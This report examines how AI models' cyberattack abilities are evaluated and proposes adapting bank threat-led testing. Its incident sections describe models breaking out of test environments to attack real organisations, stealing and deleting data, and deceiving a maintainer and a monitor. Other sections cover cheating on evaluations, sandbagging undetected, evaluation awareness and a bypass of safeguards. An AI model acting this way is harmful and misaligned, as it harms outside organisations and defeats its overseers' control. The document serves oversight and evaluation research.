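Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). But Epoch AI found it unclear whether the model had an advantage in finding flaws. A fairer test of discovery would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same software, then count the real flaws each one found.

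### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works on its own and may use up to 100 million tokens.

The results below come from AISI's posts and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

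| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare models with similar success rates. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack twice and Mythos Preview three times. That difference is too small to show which model was better, and AISI later gave GPT-5.5's total as three.

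Different ranges can also have different scoring rules. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and counts one as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one has an 81% chance of solving the range under this rule (1 − 0.9^16).

The security company Irregular scores its own range-like test, CyScenarioBench, more strictly, by the share of single attempts that succeed completely. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Google's older Gemini 3 Pro 0%. The better measure depends on the victim, because an attacker can keep trying against a company that ignores its alarms, while a bank that notices the first attempt may stop later ones.

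The Last Ones has no defenders to notice an attack, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could attack a bank with a competent blue team.

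AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. The early version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the office computers, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI now plans ranges with active defences, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

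### Studies of people using a model

In all these tests the model works alone, but many criminals would work alongside it. An uplift study compares how people perform with and without the model.

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model helped people hack. Thirty-one novices and 31 experts attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a similar challenge using the internet and the model. The model made no significant difference to either group. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was. A better design would have half the participants start with the model.

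The result is also out of date, since Llama 3 was far weaker than the models of 2026. Uplift studies are slow and need many volunteers, so a new model may well appear before the results do. They also stop being useful once a model can do the whole task alone. If Astra can break into a browser without help, a novice's score mostly shows whether the novice let the model work without interfering.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

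A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try to get a good one. This effort, called elicitation, includes writing better instructions, giving the model suitable tools, letting it work for longer and removing the safeguards that make it refuse.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use makes a large difference to how well it performs. On The Last Ones, the best models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the 2.5 million allowed in AISI's short exercises. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have badly underestimated them.

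Refusals can distort results just as much. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on its actual answers, but 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The true figure is presumably in between. Cyber evaluators try to avoid this problem by switching off safeguards, as AISI and CAISI did for the US models they compared with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

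Even a careful test can underestimate a model's cyber ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluation results as a lower bound, because longer runs, further training or better tools might reveal more. Attackers have months to look for such improvements after a model's release. Evaluators therefore learn more from a success than from a failure, which may only mean that they stopped too early.

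Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the hidden text through a mistake in the set-up gets the same score as one that breaks in as intended, unless somebody reads the record of what it did.

A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this without getting caught, the company's monitors didn't detect it. Evaluators therefore can't rely on those monitors to catch a model that hides its abilities, though the test doesn't show that Astra would do so without being told to.

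### When a score triggers stronger safeguards

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
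- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, which made Astra the first OpenAI model to do so. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

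The threshold doesn't correspond to any test score. Even a perfect score on ExploitBench isn't enough, because that test gives the model the flaws to exploit. OpenAI also relied on experts who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to judge from these two products whether Astra could do the same elsewhere. Given those results, OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples.

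Google DeepMind's framework bases its cyber threshold on how much a model would help people carry out high-impact attacks. A model that is good at hacking but needs frequent human guidance might therefore cross Google's threshold without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical.

### Who decides what to test and publish

Developers write these frameworks themselves, choose most of the tests, and decide how much detail to put in the system card. Anthropic, for instance, names four of the tests on which Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, and reports that Mythos 5.1 at least matched Mythos 5 overall. Readers have to trust that the company chose informative tests and ran them well.

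Government testing provides a partial check. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under voluntary arrangements, so its access depends on the developers' consent. Some let it test models before release with their safeguards switched off. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a method that got past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

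Nobody needs such permission to use an open-weight model once its developer has released it. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Keeping a dangerous closed model away from the public may therefore delay wide access to similar abilities by only a few months.

Laws now require some of this work:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Main duties |
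|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | For the strictest duties, providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
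| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills in much of the detail of the AI Act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risk that a model will enable large-scale cyberattacks, elicit its abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't.

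California's law is narrower on cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition also covers expert help for someone making a biological weapon, but doesn't mention such help for a human hacker. The law reserves the term "critical safety incident" for serious events, such as a death, an injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A model breaking into a company during a test and stealing a few hundred records would probably not qualify.

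None of these laws requires a particular cyber test or sets a maximum score, so a developer can obey them all and still largely choose how it tests.

### How Claude broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, while working on ExploitGym, had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

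Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It told or tried to tell the affected organisations on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

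All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither had noticed. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
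|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon the task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took several hundred records from a database and deleted data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
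| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

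The library's own security system removed the package after about an hour. Otherwise, nobody outside Anthropic seems to have raised the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached before its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions, even though the models had used basic techniques. The earliest of the report's three cases dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

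### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test set-up. It said the models had been told they were offline, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly.

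The best evidence comes from Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, which restarted the model at various points and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but generally attacked anyway, stopping only when the signs were unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

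The research model stopped its attack, but this is less reassuring than it seemed in July because the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic replayed the case.

The two explanations can both be true. Anthropic still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But proper isolation would only have hidden the models' recklessness, which might then have appeared somewhere it could do more harm.

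Anthropic also rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is uncertain what they would have done on the real internet.

Anthropic has since introduced closer monitoring, secured its test environments and set conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Its release tests now include a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted area. The monitoring still has a weakness, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated claims about a simulation misled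 the monitor.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. Anthropic has also raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models will cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low".

### The other incidents

AISI also had an incident in the same week as Anthropic's search. It ran a cyber range challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

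In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but thought several cases had come close to causing it.

Here AISI gave the models internet access deliberately, because real attackers have it and the models needed to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. It also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the right information.

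AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic had. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped every run within an hour. However, the team found the problem through general security monitoring, not because anyone was watching the test. AISI is now adding limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

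CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models broke into another company's systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and called it the first known breakout by Google's AI.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and tightened the isolation of its systems. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

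That looks like a clear improvement, but in simulations that AISI reported on 28 September, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The models faced different temptations in the two tests, so both results could be right. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

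## Applying the test design to AI models: threats, targets, realism and secrecy

Halden Payments hired skilled testers to find out how good its own defences were. In a capability evaluation, the model takes the testers' place, and the evaluator measures how well the model attacks a target provided only for that purpose.

A bank's test should be tailored to the bank, even though that makes the result hard to compare with another bank's. But someone evaluating AI models usually wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, so both models need to attack the same target under the same conditions.

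### Ability, safeguards and the developer's own security

People who talk about testing an AI model for cyber risk may mean any of three tests:

| Subject of the test | Who attacks | What the attackers try to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | The model | Break into a practice network |
| The safeguards against misuse | People posing as criminals | Get the model to help with a cyberattack |
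| The developer's own security | Hired testers | Steal the model or tamper with it |

The same model can do well in one test and badly in another. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI assessed GPT-5.5's ability to attack networks separately from its safeguards. A very capable model with excellent safeguards might be safe to offer online, but only while nobody steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could run the copy without the safeguards.

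The financial design fits an AI developer's own security almost exactly, because the developer also has live systems, valuable assets and security staff who might not notice an intruder. Its critical functions would include storing the weights and preparing new models for release. One flag could be to copy a dummy file from the servers that hold the weights, and one scenario could start from a dishonest engineer's laptop.

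The EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to specify which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, warns that a developer can protect its public product well and still leave its weights or training systems exposed, and says at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen. A developer can't retrieve stolen copies of its weights the way a bank can sometimes recover stolen money.

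The test design suits safeguards less well. Testers could open ordinary accounts, imitate a known criminal group and split an attack into innocent-looking requests. The staff who monitor the service for misuse would play the blue team and wouldn't know about the test. The developer would learn whether it can stop such a group, but not how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

Ability is the hardest of the three to fit in, because there is no firm whose defences the test could improve.

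### What others have proposed

No published proposal appears to use CBEST or TIBER-EU as a model for evaluating AI, though several works borrow from neighbouring fields. The judgements below on each feature are therefore original analysis unless they cite a source.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red-team exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked how the skills of likely attackers should shape them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reported that most red-teaming of generative AI still focused on tricking models with prompts, with limited attention to threat modelling. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta criticise the same narrow focus and want red teams to also examine the people and systems around a model.

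Opinions differ on whether cybersecurity is a good example to follow. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* reports that some respondents to the US government agency's consultation rejected cybersecurity practice as a model for AI, some thought it already covered AI, and others wanted to extend it. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the testing of systems against security standards "at best a partial success". His criticism applies less to threat-led tests, which don't check a bank against a fixed standard. But nobody has shown that threat-led tests reduce successful attacks, so their use in finance is not enough reason to copy them.

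Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* also draws lessons from finance, but from bank stress tests. It argues that US regulators were willing to run a rigorous stress test after the 2008 crisis because they already had money to rescue any bank that did badly.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a threat-led evaluation. The researchers used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They used incident data and interviews with experts to find the stages that take attackers the most effort, and tested a model on the skills those stages require. This is much like the way a bank's test turns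 threat intelligence into scenarios, but it involves no authority and no live target.

### The case for threat-led evaluation

The argument for bringing threat intelligence into AI evaluations has three premises:

1. Real attackers differ in their skills, resources and aims.
2. A general score doesn't show how much a model would help each kind of attacker.
3. Results for particular kinds of attacker would lead to better decisions.

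The first premise is the easiest to accept. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes. The table uses these attributes to describe two of the groups that might attack Halden, with invented details, and lists what an evaluator could change to imitate each group.

| Attribute | Fraud ring | State-backed group | What the evaluator could vary |
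|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Low | High | Who operates the model |
| Knowledge of the field | Knows common payment scams | Knows how payment systems work | Background information in the instructions |
| Organisation | Three people | A large team of specialists | Number of operators |
| Infrastructure | Laptops and an ordinary AI subscription | Its own servers and an open-weight model | Tools, and whether the safeguards are on |
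| Money | $10,000 | $1 million | Computing budget and number of attempts |
| Time | Two weeks | A year | Length of the test |

AI may make some of these differences less important. If a model can carry out a whole attack after a one-line request, the fraud ring's lack of skill hardly matters. Money would still matter, because it buys more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can afford five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can afford 100 has about an 87% chance.

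Tools would matter as well. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practical use of AI for cyber defence depends on both the model and its "harness", the tools and controls around it. The same is presumably true of attack, so a group with good programmers would get more out of the same model.

The Google DeepMind results support the second premise. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges (22%), but its success rate was 40% at staying hidden, 30% at writing malware, 11% at gathering information and only 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The overall score would have been a poor guide for a bank worried about one group of attackers. These figures are rough, since 6% probably means one success in 16, and the model is long out of date. The premise also matters less as models improve, because a model that solves nearly everything is useful to nearly every attacker.

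The third premise is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. Suppose two models have the same overall score, but one is good at deceiving helpdesks and the other can write browser exploits with expert guidance. The developer could respond to the first by watching ordinary accounts for fraud, and to the second by limiting exploit-writing to verified security professionals. The developer couldn't determine which response was needed from the overall score alone.

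These tailored responses aren't available for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or restrict it after release. Zhang still considers attacker profiles especially urgent for such models, because their developers can't undo a release. A profile is useful mainly before release, when it can help the developer decide whether to release the weights.

Developers could be much more specific about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in April 2026. Five described no cyberattacker, and others used undefined labels such as "low-skilled actor". The AI company Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Naming the attacker before the test also makes it harder to dismiss a bad result later, for instance by deciding that no real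 criminal would spend so much.

### Looking for the upper limit

A bank wants to know about probable attacks, but a capability evaluation usually has to estimate the most a model could do, because developers' thresholds depend on it. Scenarios based on known attackers may not reveal that maximum. If a model fails while imitating the fraud ring, with its small budget and simple methods, the evaluator still doesn't know what the model could do for a state.

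Relying on past attacks is a problem here too, and Zhang considers catalogues such as ATT&CK less suitable for new kinds of harm. Records of AI misuse are also limited to what people did with older models. A group that once used AI to improve its emails might use a newer model to break into the network directly.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by testing in two stages. They would first test the model without safeguards, with a generous budget and good tools, and without asking it to imitate any particular attacker. This would give the best available estimate of the upper limit of its capability. They would then run scenarios to find out which attackers could get close to that limit with the resources they have. They would take the attackers' aims and resources from threat intelligence, but could let the model choose its own methods.

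A larger share of forward-looking scenarios would also help. EU rules let a bank select only one, partly because a bank that has to pay for repairs can easily dismiss an invented attack. That reason is weaker for an AI evaluation, which doesn't require a firm to repair anything. If half of the scenarios were forward-looking, evaluators would still have others to compare with real incidents.

Invented attackers would still need to be based on evidence, which the model's own behaviour could provide. Ghanem (2025), in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, recommends that experts always spend some time trying out a new model without a fixed test, because abilities improve in uneven jumps. If the experts noticed that a model was unusually good at guessing how a network was organised, they could design a scenario around an attacker who relied on that skill. Even if the attacker seemed far-fetched,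 the scenario would test an ability the model had shown.

With these changes, threat intelligence is worth using in AI evaluations. Without them, it could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Choosing the targets

Rules on target selection can transfer with changes, and evaluators already accept the basic idea. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes using threat modelling to choose which areas outside testers should examine, and Ghanem wants ranges to represent the systems whose compromise would worry AISI most.

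AI evaluations would benefit from the EU's requirement to explain every omission. An evaluator could list the main kinds of target, such as office networks, cloud services and industrial equipment, along with the stages of an attack, then mark what it had tested and give a reason for each gap. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often overlooked how well models gather information, avoid detection and keep their access. A reader would spot these gaps much sooner in such a list than in a set of scores.

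The list should include weakly defended targets. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said on Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that no small business can be expected to take on a well-equipped hostile state. A model that can break into small firms but not banks could still do great harm, especially if it lets an attacker try to break into thousands of small firms.

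Flags could also be more like those in finance tests. A hidden piece of text is easy to score, but Ghanem notes that finding it doesn't show whether the attacker could get data out of the network or cause a real effect. A range modelled on Halden could reuse the three flags from Halden's test, so the model would have to change a shop's bank details, for example.

The main change is that evaluators can't tailor the targets to each model. They need a fixed set to compare models, and new targets once the old ones become too easy. They also need to keep the targets' details out of models' training data, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges.

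### Live systems

Tests of a model's ability shouldn't adopt the practice of attacking live systems. A bank that agrees to a threat-led test accepts some risk to learn about its own defences. If a model attacked a live hospital, patients would bear the risk so that others could learn about an AI company's product. The incidents of 2026 also showed that models may attack outsiders even when the evaluators didn't intend it.

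Evaluators still need some of the realism that live systems provide. According to Ghanem, ordinary hacking exercises lack features such as Windows computers, barriers between parts of the network, false leads and proper monitoring. He suspects that good cyber ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

Banks could help by sharing what they learned from finished tests. Halden knows which route its testers took, what the blue team noticed and how long each step lasted. Once it had repaired the weaknesses, it could let an evaluator build a range from these records, with invented names and data. The evaluator could then compare a model's result with that of Halden's testers, who needed about four weeks to get from an ordinary account to the shop's bank details. The records would still be sensitive, so Halden might agree only if a public body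 kept them.

A test of the developer's own security, by contrast, should take place on live systems, for the same reason as a bank's test. The testers would have to be just as careful, because an accident could ruin months of model training.

### Leg-ups

Leg-ups transfer well to AI testing, and evaluators already use something similar. Ghanem explains that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker was already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in. In other exercises, a person gave the model hints between steps. Evaluators could adopt finance's rules for leg-ups, which make such help easier to interpret.

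Suppose an attack has five steps. Model A succeeds at the first step 10% of the time and at each of the next four 90% of the time, as long as the previous steps worked. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%. An evaluator who ran the attack ten times would have about a 50% chance of seeing every attempt fail (0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). The evaluator might then conclude that the model was harmless, although it is very good at four of the five steps.

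If the evaluator helped Model A past the first step, it would succeed 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A second model shows why this matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the first step | 10% | 10% |
| Success at each later step | 90% | 30% |
| Success at the whole attack | 6.6% | 0.08% |
| Chance that ten full attempts all fail | 51% | 99% |
| Success if the evaluator provides the first step | 66% | 0.8% |

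Ten failures in a row would be unsurprising for either model, so full attempts alone could easily miss the difference between them. A few attempts with a leg-up would almost certainly reveal it. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank, because a criminal who buys a stolen password can skip the first step.

The 66% is Model A's chance of completing the attack after being helped past the first step, so the evaluator should report it together with the 10% for that step. Multiplying the two gives 6.6% again as the chance that Model A could carry out the attack alone, but only if a model that was helped in is in the same position as one that got in by itself. In practice, the helped model might know less about the network or have set off fewer alarms.

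The finance rules on leg-ups would need only small changes for AI models. Evaluators should decide on the help in advance, give as little as possible and record it. The deadline could be set in computing used instead of weeks, for example with a leg-up after 20 million tokens without progress. Every model should get the same help at the same point, because otherwise the comparison may reflect how much help the testers gave instead of how capable the models are. Evaluators should give expert hints only in scenarios where the attacker would have an expert.

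### Secrecy

A bank keeps its test secret from the blue team because defenders who expect an attack behave differently. A capability evaluation measures the model's behaviour, and hiding the test from a model is much harder. A bank's testers arrive through the same systems as real criminals, whereas a model in a cyber range finds an invented company, few signs of daily work and instructions to break in.

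Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of both and asked them which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

Research from 2025 had similar findings. On one benchmark, models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which they acted as agents. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the exact purpose of a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

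These scores probably overstate what a model notices by itself during an attack, because the researchers asked directly. The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues included records from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 60% of these records as tests when asked one question and at least 95% when asked another.

The effect of recognising a test is harder to predict for a model than for a blue team. A model might hold back, use its knowledge of the test to cheat, or take risks because it assumes no real people will be harmed. But recognising a test does not distort a measurement of ability if the model still tries its best. Evaluators of ability therefore need to know whether the model is really trying, which is a different problem from keeping it unaware of the test. Secrecy matters much more for tests of how a model chooses to behave.

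To check whether a model is holding back, evaluators could train it further on similar tasks. A large improvement after very little training would be suspicious. Researchers have also changed a model's behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test, though this requires access that outside evaluators rarely have. At a minimum, evaluators should publish how easily models recognise a test along with the test's results, as Li and colleagues advise.

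More realistic ranges would make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. But a model that can't distinguish a range from the internet also can't detect when it has left the range by accident, so evaluators must rely more on technical barriers to contain it as ranges become more realistic.

The duty of secrecy is easier to apply to people. The developer's training staff shouldn't see the tasks beforehand, because they could train the model to solve them or to fail them. Human defenders could also monitor a range without knowing when an attack will come. If they were on duty for three months and the model attacked during only two weeks of that period, the evaluator would find out whether the model can avoid detection when defenders aren't expecting an attack.

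## Applying the oversight to AI developers: independence, approval, attestation and penalties

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the developer decides who runs it, what they may examine and which results the public sees. In finance, an authority checks the scope and plan beforehand and receives the results afterwards. AI developers mostly settle these matters privately with evaluators they have chosen.

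### Whether AI testing needs an outside authority

The case for giving a public authority a similar role in AI rests on four premises:

1. Developers gain from narrow tests.
2. An authority can limit this by approving the scope and plan before testing starts.
3. The authority can get the skill and access it needs.
4. The benefit is worth the delay.

A developer has a reason not to test its model too thoroughly, because a dangerous result may force it to postpone a release or pay for stronger safeguards. It can also keep a test narrow. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*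 (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time.

Access has improved since 2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. In 2026, some evaluators began to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment. The table compares the terms of these assessments, using two Reuters reports, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

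| Evaluator and developer | People, time and access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One person each for three weeks, escorted on site | A broad summary; they couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six people, with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
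| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential facts, but not simply because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

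These assessments cover biological risks, model behaviour and how companies monitor their models, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of hacking ability. But they show how much the terms depend on what each evaluator can negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

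OpenAI's November agreement with METR is the clearest example of a developer narrowing a test. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a first assessment of a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had outlined.

Developers don't always prefer narrow tests, though. A flaw that an evaluator finds is much less embarrassing than one that lets a model break into another company, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings without being legally required to. The first premise is therefore true of developers' incentives, even if some developers sometimes resist them.

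There is less evidence for the second premise, because no authority yet approves the scope of an AI evaluation the way the ECB approves the scope of a bank's test. In the METR case, OpenAI would have had to list the training runs and incidents it wanted to leave out and give an official a reason for each. It might have had good reasons, but METR wouldn't have had to argue about them alone.

A plan agreed in advance also stops a developer from running ten tests and reporting the three that look best. However, an evaluator who follows the plan too strictly could miss something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues suggest recording the plan before testing, allowing changes with a written reason, and reporting planned and exploratory results separately. That would work well for cyber tests because a model may find a route the designers never considered.

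Governments have shown they can acquire some of the skill and access. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with five major developers (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Developers also give it model versions with weaker safeguards and let it test them in classified settings (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). But CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and its access, like AISI's, depended on the developers' consent.

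The EU has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Legal access is of limited use without enough people to analyse what it provides. When METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved.

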